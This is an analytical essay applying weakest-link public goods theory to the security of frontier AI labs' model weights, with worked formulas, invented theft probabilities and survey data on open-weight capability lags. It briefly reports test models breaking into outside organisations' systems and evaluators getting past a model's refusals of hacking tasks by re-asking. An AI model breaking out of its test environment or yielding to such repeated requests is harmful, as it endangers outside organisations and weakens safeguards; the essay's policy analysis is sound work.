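# Does the least secure AI lab set the security of them all? Weakest-link public goods theory applied to frontier AI labs

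## The question and the economics behind it

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models. Suppose that several labs hold models that would be about equally dangerous in the hands of a hostile state or a criminal group. A thief needs only one of those models and can target the lab that is easiest to rob, so strong precautions at the other labs do not stop the theft. By this argument, the least secure lab determines how well protected all the labs are, along with everyone a stolen model could harm.

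The reasoning comes from the economics of public goods. Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, set out the weakest-link case in 1983 with a story about dikes. Whether the reasoning applies to AI labs depends on facts about models, labs and thieves that are outside the theory.

### What a thief would take

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on a huge body of data. The American research organisation RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts on protecting weights, singled them out because they embody nearly everything that is expensive about building a model: the data, the algorithmic improvements and the computing power. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids those costs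 and needs only two other things to run the model. The first is its architecture, the structure that exists before training, which many employees know and which a thief might infer from the weights. The second is computing power, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes, about four for every three words). The thief pays that price with each use and still has to obtain suitable chips, but making a model costs far more than using a stolen one.

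A finished model is "a large file on a computer", as Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* puts it, so a stolen copy of the weights works as well as the original. For somebody who means harm, the copy is better than ordinary access. A paying customer reaches the model through the lab's own interface, where the lab can refuse requests and watch for abuse, but someone who holds the weights can run the model without those limits. The lab also can't take the copy back. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports from 2023 about a Meta language model and from January 2024 about one from the French company Mistral.

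A lab that suffers a theft loses a trade secret and perhaps some revenue, while other people bear the rest of the damage. In a December 2024 paper for Forethought, a research organisation, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar described two ways this could happen. Stolen weights could spread to people who would use them to cause a catastrophe, a danger they thought greater the more the technology favours attack over defence. A rival state, by which they meant China, could also use a theft to catch up. They noted that the United States must therefore discount any lead it has by the chance that China steals the leading model. Most of the people exposed to these harms have no say over any lab's security budget.

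### Public goods and free riding

A public good benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they helped to provide it. National defence is the usual example. Zycher explains in *Defense* that protecting one resident leaves no less protection for the others, and that people who pay little or no tax are protected along with those who pay a lot. This creates an incentive to free ride, which means taking the benefit and letting others pay for it. If enough people free ride, the group gets less of the good than its members would have been willing to pay for together.

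Computer security can have the same structure. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* starts with teams of programmers and system administrators whose combined care keeps a system running. Each person benefits from the others' care and is tempted to shirk.

Keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands fits the definition of a public good fairly well. If every lab that holds such a model protects it, the benefit reaches hospitals, governments and rival firms that paid nothing towards it. The fit is imperfect because a lab also has private reasons to guard its weights, so free riding need not drive its security spending to zero. But the lab may spend only as much as suits its own business, even though a theft would harm outsiders far more than it would harm the lab.

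### Three ways for efforts to combine

Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the total of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions can also combine in other ways. He called the rule for combining them the "social composition function"; a plainer name is aggregation rule. The rule affects how people behave. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, by Harrison and Hirshleifer, confirmed in experiments the theoretical prediction that people free ride least when the smallest contribution decides the outcome and most when the largest does. Sandler (2006) traced the consequences for alliances, counter-terrorism and efforts to curb weapons proliferation. The last of these is probably the closest older parallel to the problem of AI weights.

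The traditional case is summation, in which the level of the public good depends on the total of all efforts. The Richmond Fed's *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) gives cutting greenhouse gas emissions as an example. A tonne of emissions avoided counts the same whichever country avoids it, and no country's cuts are enough if the others keep polluting.

Under the weakest-link rule, the level of a public good equals the smallest individual effort. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* retells Hirshleifer's example of Anarchia, a low-lying island where each inhabitant can build a dike against the rising sea. The water comes in over the lowest stretch and floods the whole island, so any height a resident adds above that level is wasted. Likewise, a convoy that has to stay together crosses the ocean at the speed of its slowest ship.

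Under the best-shot rule, the level equals the largest effort. In the companion example, several missile-defence batteries fire at a single incoming missile, and if the best shot hits, it does not matter how widely the others missed. The Richmond Fed's example is asteroid defence, where one successful interception protects every country, including those without a space programme.

Missile defence also shows how easily one can pick the wrong rule from a description of the technology. *SDI, NATO, and the Social Composition Function* (2014) tested whether the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, had moved NATO from summation towards best-shot, and found no such shift in data on the allies from 1970 to 1990. It attributed this to the programme being a public good for the United States but not for NATO as a whole. The answer therefore depended on which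 group was considered, as it may for AI labs, where the group could be one lab's customers, one country or the whole world.

Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the efforts of n contributors, and let X be the resulting level of the public good. Varian explained the three formulas with a city under attack. The table adds invented numbers for three builders who contribute 2, 3 and 7 units of work.

| Rule | Formula | The city's defences | Level X for efforts 2, 3, 7 | Level if the lowest contributor adds 1 | Level if the highest contributor adds 1 |
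|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | One wall, whose strength depends on all the work put into it | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Weakest-link | X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | One wall of uneven height, only as good as its lowest point | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Best-shot | X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | Several walls, of which only the highest matters | 7 | 7 | 8 |

The last two columns are the most useful in practice. Someone with one more unit of work to give can give it to any builder under summation, must give it to the builder with the lowest contribution under weakest-link, and should give it to the builder with the highest under best-shot.

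Varian then used a separate function to turn the strength produced by the aggregation rule into a probability that the defence holds. He wrote this probability as P(F(x₁, x₂)), where F is one of the three rules and P rises with F, and worked out how much effort self-interested defenders would choose under each rule. People discussing labs can easily confuse effort, such as a security budget, with the probability of a theft. Two labs with equal budgets can face quite different chances of theft, for instance because one has far more people who need access to the weights.

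### Between the pure cases

Real problems often fall between these rules. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to his original article, gave a formula that covers the range from summation to weakest-link:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The contributions are ordered from smallest to largest, and each w is the weight on one contribution (a multiplier, unrelated to the weights of an AI model). If every w equals 1, the formula is a plain sum. If the first w equals 1 and the others equal 0, only the smallest contribution counts. If the weights decline gradually, the formula gives what later economists called a weaker-link rule, under which low contributions count for more than high ones but do not alone determine the level of the public good.

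Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, illustrated the weaker-link rule with two contributors. When each gives one unit, each receives a benefit of 4, before costs. When one gives two units and the other gives nothing, each receives 3. Under a summation rule, the two cases would produce equal benefits, and under a strict weakest-link rule, the second would produce none. Arce and Sandler thought that the strict forms of both weakest-link and best-shot were uncommon among the international problems they considered, and they classed the protection of networked computers against viruses as weaker-link. This is some reason to treat a strict weakest-link claim about AI labs as a strong claim, though most of their examples did not involve an intelligent opponent looking for the weakest point.

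Brooks had a more basic complaint, that the weakest-link rule does not hold even on Anarchia. A resident can build a dike around his whole plot, including the side that faces his neighbour. If two people share a square island equally, each has two side-lengths of sea frontage, and the inner dike adds one more. By building 50% more dike of the same height, the resident stops depending on his neighbour. The objection seems right to me for islands. It also suggests a useful test for other cases, which is whether the people at risk can protect themselves separately and how much more they would have to spend to do it.

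The options for separate protection against a stolen AI model look mixed. Guarding its own weights, even perfectly, does not protect a lab from a model stolen from a competitor. Potential victims may be able to protect themselves in part. A bank that hardens its computers against intrusion is better off whichever lab's model the intruder uses, but it is harder to see how a household could protect itself against a new pathogen. The weakest-link argument is strongest where such separate protection is poor or very expensive.

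### The claim about AI labs

A commenter in the online discussion of the Forethought paper applied the weakest-link idea directly to AI labs. Davidson and Hadshar had asked in the paper whether the West should merge its efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can) into a single project, and had found the effect on security unclear. The commenter disagreed, writing that several projects could not come near the security of one because overall security "ends up being that of the weakest link". Others in the thread disputed how much this proves about merging. The remark is a single sentence with no model or data behind it, so it needs to be stated more exactly before anyone can check it.

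Suppose three imaginary labs, A, B and C, have models of similar ability. A lab's theft probability is the chance that a given attacker obtains its weights within a stated period. Over one year, it is 5% for A, 10% for B and 40% for C. These figures are invented and are not estimates for any real company. The least secure lab is the one with the highest theft probability, so under the strict weakest-link claim the world's exposure to a stolen model is C's 40%. If A spent heavily to cut its theft probability from 5% to 1%, that exposure would not change. If C came down to B's level, the exposure would fall to 10%. Under a best-shot rule, the exposure would be A's 5%, however weak C's security was.

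Which description is closer to the truth for real labs depends first on what needs protecting, because that determines the aggregation rule. It also depends on which labs hold a model worth stealing for the attacker's purpose, how secure each of those labs is, and what options the attacker has, including whether it can try several labs or only one. The next step is to predict how much security the labs will choose if nobody makes them do more. It makes sense to compare remedies, such as raising the weakest lab's security or reducing the number of labs, only after these questions are answered.

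## Deciding what is protected and which rule applies

"AI security" covers several things people may want to protect, and an aggregation rule that fits one can be wrong for another. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about AI safety in general. It matches summation to jointly writing safety assessment standards, weakest-link to basic monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI, and best-shot to research breakthroughs that everyone can then adopt. It describes the three as approaches that policymakers can select and combine, which is slightly misleading, because a government can choose which good to pay for but the way that good works determines the rule.

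### A test for substitution

In most cases, the rule depends on whether more effort at one lab can make up for less at another. One way to test this is to consider what would happen if a unit of effort moved from the lab that does least to the lab that does most. If the level of the good would stay the same, the rule is summation. If the level would fall, low efforts count for more, and the rule is weakest-link or weaker-link. If the level would rise, high efforts count for more, and the rule is best-shot or better-shot. Low efforts under weaker-link and high efforts under better-shot do not decide the level alone.

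Arce and Sandler also gave a better-shot example with two contributors. Each receives 6 when both give one unit, and 7 when one gives two units and the other gives nothing. They cited the Salk and Sabin polio vaccines as a case where even the second-best effort brought some benefit, which it would not have done under a strict best-shot rule.

A further step is to distinguish weakest-link from weaker-link by whether the other contributors can restore the old level after the lowest contributor cuts its effort. Under weakest-link they cannot, however much they add, while under weaker-link they may be able to, but only by adding more than the lowest contributor took away.

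### Six goods that people call security

Suppose the aim is to keep a dangerous capability, such as skill at designing pathogens, away from a criminal group. The group needs only one stolen model, and a second theft would add little harm, so the rule is close to weakest-link. The match is not exact because a group that fails to steal from lab C may then try lab A, so A's defences matter too.

A capability can also spread without theft of weights. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage described distillation, in which an attacker trains a model on the outputs of somebody else's. He thought people sometimes overstate what it achieves. He had not seen conclusive evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek partly distilled its R1 model from OpenAI's o1, and even if it did, R1 did less well than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks. Still, a lab could guard its weights perfectly and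 lose some of the capability through its public interface, so "effort" here has to include more than securing the weights.

Keeping one country's lead in AI is a different good. The lead is the gap between that country's best model and its rival's best. Suppose, with invented figures, that lab A is twelve months ahead of a foreign rival and lab C, in the same country as A, is three months ahead. If the rival steals C's model, the country still leads by nine months, but if it steals A's, the lead is gone. Security at A therefore matters most, even if A is already the best-protected lab. None of the three pure rules describes this, because they depend only on the size of each effort, not on whose it is. If A and C had equally good models, however, the theft of C's would erase the whole lead, and the rule would be weakest-link again. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build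 artificial superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything), treats weight theft as a significant threat to an American lead and warns that sophisticated states may succeed despite stringent security.

Labs also have algorithmic secrets, the methods that let them train better models or use them more efficiently, and these leak differently from weights. Brundage estimated that the weights of a trillion-parameter model would fill a few terabytes, and a lab can limit how fast data leaves its data centre. A person can remember an algorithmic secret and pass it on in a sentence or two, and employees who change companies take secrets with them. Brundage suspected that protecting a large fraction of these secrets would cost too much, but thought that labs could secure the weights of the most capable models.

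If A, B and C all know the same method, a spy can learn it from whichever lab is most careless, so the rule for that secret is weakest-link. The secrecy of a method that only A knows depends on A alone. Each time a secret reaches another lab, through a new hire or a published hint, there is one more place it can leak from. The weakest link for secrets may be a different lab from the weakest link for weights, because a company can have strict controls on its servers and researchers who talk freely.

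Inventing better defences is close to best-shot, provided that the inventor publishes, since a secret method protects only its inventor. If one lab or university works out a sound way for employees to use a model without being able to copy it, the others can adopt the design, no matter how many other teams failed. Brundage expected published results of this kind to raise the "waterline" of the whole sector at much lower cost than if every company worked alone. Better-shot may be the more accurate description, since a second method is useful if somebody finds a flaw in the first. But a lab that never adopts a published method is no harder to steal from than before, so research can follow a best-shot rule while the protection it makes possible stays close to weakest-link.

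Pooling reports of attacks roughly follows the summation rule. A report from B about a new kind of intrusion helps A and C look for it, and a report from C helps A and B. The fit is only rough because the tenth report of the same attack adds less than the first, and because A cannot report something that only C saw. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit through which labs exchange information, and notes that very few details of the mechanism are public. It lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The pool therefore contains only what these six choose to share, and no reports from Chinese developers.

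Reports also have to be comparable to be useful together. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes how older fields handle this. The International Health Regulations require participants to report warning signs within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency supplies a standard vocabulary for classifying incidents, so nobody has to negotiate the meaning of a report during a crisis. Mengesha thought AI would be harder to standardise because its harms often lack clear boundaries. For example, a disruption that starts as a computer intrusion could end by compromising safety procedures in a biology laboratory.

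The last good is keeping models under test from acting on outside systems. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of outside organisations. Each lab's tests carry their own risk of such an accident, with no thief choosing the easiest lab, and the victims may have no connection with the lab. If A's model disrupts a hospital and C's disrupts a bank, the harms add up. Better containment at A lowers the total even if C stays careless, so the rule is closer to summation. The rule moves towards weakest-link if a single failure could do such large or irreversible damage that a second would hardly matter.

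The ability to respond after such a failure is itself a public good. Mengesha argued that the labs' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what happens when it fails. An effective response may need labs, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and governments to act together, and none of them has authority over the rest. Free riding is likely because the benefits would be widely spread, while the burden would fall on whoever slows down or pays for capacity that sits idle until an emergency.

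| Good | Can more effort at one lab make up for less at another? | Closest rule | Where extra effort helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a dangerous capability from spreading | Hardly, if any capable lab's model will do | Weakest-link | The least secure lab that has the capability |
| Keeping one country's lead | Hardly, if the leading lab is the one that does less | Mostly the leading lab's own effort; weakest-link if the labs are level | The leading lab |
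| Keeping an algorithmic secret that several labs know | No, because each can leak the whole secret | Weakest-link among the labs that know it | The lab most likely to leak it |
| Inventing better defences | Yes, if the successful team publishes | Best-shot or better-shot | The team most likely to succeed |
| Pooling reports of attacks | Mostly, unless only one lab saw the attack | Roughly summation | Any lab with something new to report |
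| Keeping models under test from acting on outside systems | Yes, while separate harms add up | Summation for limited harm; closer to weakest-link for catastrophic harm | Wherever it prevents the most expected harm |

### How far a rule is from weakest-link

Calling a good "weaker-link" leaves open whether it is almost a plain sum or almost a strict minimum. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, used a formula that covers the whole range, building on an extension of the standard model that Cornes had proposed in 1993. If every contributor has the same importance, it becomes the generalised mean:

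M = ((x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ) / n)^(1/r)

The calculation raises each effort to the power r, averages the results and then reverses the power. When r is 1, M is the ordinary average, which is the sum divided by the number of contributors. As r falls towards minus infinity, M approaches the smallest effort, and as r rises towards plus infinity, M approaches the largest. Values of r below 1 give weaker-link rules and values above 1 give better-shot rules. (At r = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so mathematicians use its limit there, the geometric mean.)

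Each imaginary lab's security score is its chance of keeping its weights for a year, which is one minus its theft probability. The scores are 0.95 for A, 0.90 for B and 0.60 for C, all based on invented theft probabilities. When r is −1, M is the harmonic mean, which is three divided by the sum of 1/0.95, 1/0.90 and 1/0.60. That sum is about 3.83, so M is about 0.78. The table gives M for several exponents and for two possible improvements of the same size.

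| Exponent r | Rule | M for 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 | M if C rises to 0.65 | M if A rises to 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity | Minimum (weakest-link) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| −10 | Strongly weaker-link | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean (weaker-link) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 1 | Average (summation) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10 | Strongly better-shot | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Plus infinity | Maximum (best-shot) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

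Under the harmonic mean, a small improvement at C counts for about two and a half times as much as the same improvement at A. Scores also cannot exceed 1, which limits how far A can compensate for C. Making A impossible to rob would offset only a fall in C's score from 0.60 to about 0.58. A rule that allows substitution can therefore leave very little room for it once the stronger labs already score high.

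M is an index of how efforts combine, not a probability. The chance of a theft depends on which labs the attacker tries and how often. The formula also doesn't determine the right exponent for a given good, which depends on facts about the good, such as whether a second stolen model would add anything to the first.

The choice of exponent also builds in an easily missed assumption about what happens when one contributor gives nothing. For negative values of r, Cornes and Hartley set the overall level to zero in that case, however much the others give. An analyst who picks the harmonic mean as a moderate compromise has therefore assumed that one completely insecure lab reduces overall security to zero. Arce and Sandler's weaker-link examples are milder, because one contributor acting alone still produces some benefit.

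Cornes and Hartley's full formula also gives each contributor its own multiplier. This would suit the case of a national lead, where A's security should get a large multiplier because of what A's model can do, whether A spends more or less on security than its competitors.

### Who benefits from stronger protection

The argument so far has assumed that better protection is good for the group in question, which is debatable when the group is the whole world. *Hot Take*, a short post on an online forum, compares two extremes. If anyone could easily steal any model, training one would bring no commercial or military advantage, and few would pay for it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build artificial general intelligence could dominate everyone else, so there would be a huge incentive to race. Each step towards better security would then make racing more attractive.

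Other writers take the danger of domination seriously without drawing this conclusion about security. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* describes how a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers might quickly develop weapons that overwhelm its rivals and perhaps undermine nuclear deterrence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) says it is deeply uncertain whether such a decisive advantage is technically possible, but adds that rivals who feared for their survival might risk nuclear escalation to prevent it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that at most one party could win the race, that the winner might not be the United States, and that humanity could lose control of AI in the process. If these fears are sound, a theft that let a rival catch up might sometimes make the world safer than it would be if one state held the technology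 alone.

The part of this argument about incentives fits the evidence poorly, as *Hot Take* concedes. It predicts that nobody will invest heavily while security is weak, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the explicit goal of building artificial general intelligence. A commenter on *Information security considerations for AI and the long term* had earlier wondered whether expected theft explained why no company had spent a billion dollars training a single model, but also expected firms to insure against theft fairly cheaply. One likely explanation for the investment is that a foreign intelligence service can copy a model without taking the lab's paying customers, so expected theft would discourage spending less than predicted.

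The main reply concerns proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more and more actors. Security weak enough to let a cautious rival take a model and restore the balance of power may also let in criminals and terrorists, whom the threat of retaliation may not restrain. In a strategy paper on superintelligence, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed separate remedies for bids for dominance and for proliferation. They relied on deterrence to stop a state from seeking dominance, with rivals threatening to sabotage its AI projects. They relied on nonproliferation, which includes information security, to limit the spread of capabilities that people could turn into weapons. These remedies could conflict, since defences that keep thieves out of a data centre may also keep saboteurs out.

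The proliferation reply seems stronger to me, mainly because the two sides have different attackers in mind. Measures that stop a criminal group but not a leading intelligence service reduce proliferation and leave the balance between great powers almost unchanged. The worry about domination applies only to protection good enough to defeat the strongest states. *The Manhattan Trap* calls perfect security impossible and notes that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. The forum post's author also conceded that the case for more security is much stronger for anyone mainly worried about misuse. But someone who worries mostly about one government gaining unchecked power has reason to hesitate over the last and most expensive improvements.

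### Choosing the rule too early

Which rule applies depends on the good being protected and the attacker, but people usually choose the rule first. They apply "security is only as strong as its weakest link" to whatever they mean by AI security because it sounds like a fact about computers. In the case of nuclear weapons, Arce and Sandler listed the promotion of nonproliferation as a better-shot good, while guarding bomb material against a terrorist who needs only one source looks much closer to weakest-link. Both classifications can be right, because promoting nonproliferation may depend mostly on the most active and influential governments, but their diplomacy does not secure a badly guarded store in another country.

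The same mistake can misdirect a budget for AI security. Suppose C's model trails far behind A's. A government trying to keep its national lead would waste most of the money it spent at C. If it instead wanted to deny criminals a capability that both models have, it would waste most of what it spent at A. If the aim is to invent a new defence, the money should go to whoever is most likely to succeed, which may be a university with no model to steal.

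Leaving out the attacker is just as serious, because the probability of theft depends on both the lab and the attacker. The figures of 5%, 10% and 40% might apply to a criminal group. For the best-equipped intelligence service, the probabilities at the same hypothetical labs might be 90%, 92% and 95%. C would still be the weakest link, but raising its security to A's standard would lower its probability of theft by only five percentage points.

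## Deciding which labs count: capability gaps and time lags

A lab that is easy to rob endangers other people only if its model gives thieves something they can't already get. If criminals can already download a model as good as lab C's, the 40% chance of a theft at C hardly matters. Applying the weakest-link claim therefore requires knowing which labs have models worth stealing and how much a theft from each would add to what thieves can already do.

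### Months of advantage

Time is a convenient unit for this. The leading lab's best model is the reference point, and every other model trails it by some number of months. The thief's gain is the number of months by which the stolen model is ahead of the best model that the thief could otherwise use, or zero if it is not ahead:

gain = max(0, lag of the best alternative − lag of the stolen model)

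Suppose a thief's best alternative is an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and that such models trail the leader by four months. Lab A leads, B is two months behind and C is six months behind. Stealing from A would put the thief four months ahead of the open-weight model, stealing from B would put them two months ahead, and stealing from C would gain them nothing. However poor C's security is, it doesn't add to the danger, so the least secure lab that counts is B, with its hypothetical theft probability of 10%.

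Suppose C then trains a better model and moves up to one month behind the leader. Stealing from C would now gain a thief three months, so C counts. Under the strict weakest-link rule, exposure rises from 10% to 40%, although no lab's security has changed.

Whether a lab counts depends as much on the open-weight lag as on the lab's own lag. The labs below are hypothetical, but 2026 estimates and forecasts of the real lag include four, six and nine months.

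| Lab | Months behind the leader | Gain if open-weight models trail by 4 months | Gain if they trail by 6 months | Gain if they trail by 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C with a better model | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

"Months behind" can mean two things. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leaders reached the laggard's present level) from a forward-looking one (how long the laggard will need to reach the leaders' present level). Theft saves the forward-looking gap, because that is how long the thief would otherwise have to wait. Published figures usually give the backward-looking gap because the forward-looking one is a forecast. The two are equal if open-weight developers keep trailing by the same interval, but if those developers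 slow down, theft saves more time than the measured lag.

### Thresholds of danger

A relative measure suits someone who worries about a rival catching up. For misuse by criminals, an absolute test of whether a model can give real help with a particular dangerous task, such as breaking into a company's network, is often more useful. Several labs may pass that test, whatever their rank.

Suppose A's models passed the threshold three months ago. B, two months behind, has also passed it, but C and the open-weight models have not. A thief who wants only this capability can get it from either A or B, and A's two-month lead makes no difference. If A passed the threshold five months ago, the open-weight models have passed it too, so the thief gains nothing by stealing even A's model.

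If lags are constant, a lab counts at any one threshold for as long as it leads open-weight models. A counts for four months, from the day its model acquires the capability until an open-weight model does, and B counts for two. C never counts, because it reaches the threshold after open-weight models do. Good security at A and B therefore delays the spread of each capability by a few months at most, though new capabilities keep arriving and a new period begins with each one.

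Open-weight models already have some worrying skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research organisation's work on the subject, includes an October 2026 report on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Because its weights are public, a criminal could use it this way without stealing a model from a lab.

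Progress is also uneven. In April 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, they showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began in 2023. A lab may lack the dangerous skill entirely if it is one month behind a jump like that, but may lack very little if it is six months behind during a slow period.

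### How far open-weight models trail

The most careful general measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading model comes from Epoch AI. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. An earlier Epoch study found a gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

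"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark results, recalculated the scores, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of these trials. When the test required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, and Epoch AI has separately found that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress. Whether a lab like C, six months behind, has anything worth stealing depends on whether one uses four, six or seven months as the gap.

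Epoch AI also gave two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Closed labs also don't always release their best models. The second reason matters especially for theft, because a thief inside a lab's network can take an unreleased model.

The same data give a rough estimate of real companies' advantage in months. The table compares four American models with Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released this open-weight model in April 2026. The table converts score gaps to months at 14 points a year and rounds to the nearest month.

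| Company and model | Score in May 2026 | Months behind GPT-5.5 Pro | Months ahead of Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2 | 4 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3 | 4 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4 | 3 |

The order of the four is not reliable, because Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Muse Spark, 151.5 to 163.7, includes the scores of the other three. The table also leaves out unreleased models such as Mythos Preview. But stealing from any of the four would probably have benefited the thief that spring, so at least four labs counted.

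### Cyber capabilities

The gap in the skill that a thief wants can differ from the gap in overall scores. AISI tested cyber skills and in July 2026 put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. One of its two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems that a technically minded beginner could solve to ones for people with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier.

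The other test was a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treated this as weaker evidence because it had only a few such simulations, and because a model may stall for lack of either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so the results are a poor guide to what a model could do to a well-defended company, though this limitation affects open and closed models alike.

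CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached a similar result with its own tests. It matched GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and its overall capabilities to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That put GLM-5.2 about four months behind in cyber capabilities and six months behind overall. CAISI's full assessment also found it significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

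Neither institute's cyber results measure the lag in biology or any other dangerous field, and AISI warned against extrapolating from them. A lab could therefore count for one kind of misuse but not another.

### Newer estimates

The record since July does not show a steady trend. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 ten weeks later and that it rivalled leading American models on key benchmarks. These general scores did little to refute Amodei's claim about cyber capabilities. AISI and CAISI jointly tested K3 on offensive cyber tasks and found it well behind the leading American models, though ahead of GLM-5.2, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In October,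 Epoch AI estimated the cyber lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Epoch's cyber index differs from AISI's tests, so its estimate is not good evidence that the gap had widened since the summer.

A forecast from June shows the danger of relying on one index. In *Prediction*, a post on the blog of his AI company Doubleword, Dborin (2026) extended a trend line for the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and projected that the gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He then repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks and found that the average gap had stayed almost flat at just under five months. When the day came, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put two open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo, 93 and 177 days behind, respectively.

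The nine-month figure is a projection from *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, a late-November article in Tom's Hardware. The article took Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and argued that the gap could grow to nine because of tighter American rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and stronger defences against distillation. It noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but that Artificial Analysis had recently changed its methods in ways that lowered the relative position of Chinese models. Three to seven months seems a reasonable working range for the lag at the end of 2026, and the higher end is safer for cyber skills.

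### The changing lead

The ranking of the closed labs is less stable than the gap between them and the open-weight models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Capabilities Index for about a year from March 2023, and that no later model has led for a third as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* cited Epoch AI figures showing that the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. These figures count models, so some of the changes may be a company's new model passing its own earlier one.

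Seven weeks is much shorter than even a four-month open-weight lag. A model can therefore be overtaken twice and still be better than any open-weight model a thief could download. This means that labs behind the current leader can also have models worth stealing.

Rankings change quickly, so it is also unwise to base a lab's security on its current rank. If C is six months behind today but will be one month behind after its next release, it needs strong protection by the day it finishes training that model. Few companies could rebuild their security in a few weeks, so a lab that could plausibly overtake the open-weight models should prepare as though it already had.

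### Alternatives to theft

The best alternative to a stolen model depends on who the thief is. A criminal group can download published weights or try to bypass the safeguards on a closed model. A government with a strong AI industry can also use its own companies' unreleased models, and those companies can learn from foreign competitors.

For misuse, a published model is nearly a full substitute for a stolen one of equal ability, because the developer has lost control of the copies in either case. The published model's built-in safeguards may also be weak. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, mainly those that involved reverse-engineering software, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

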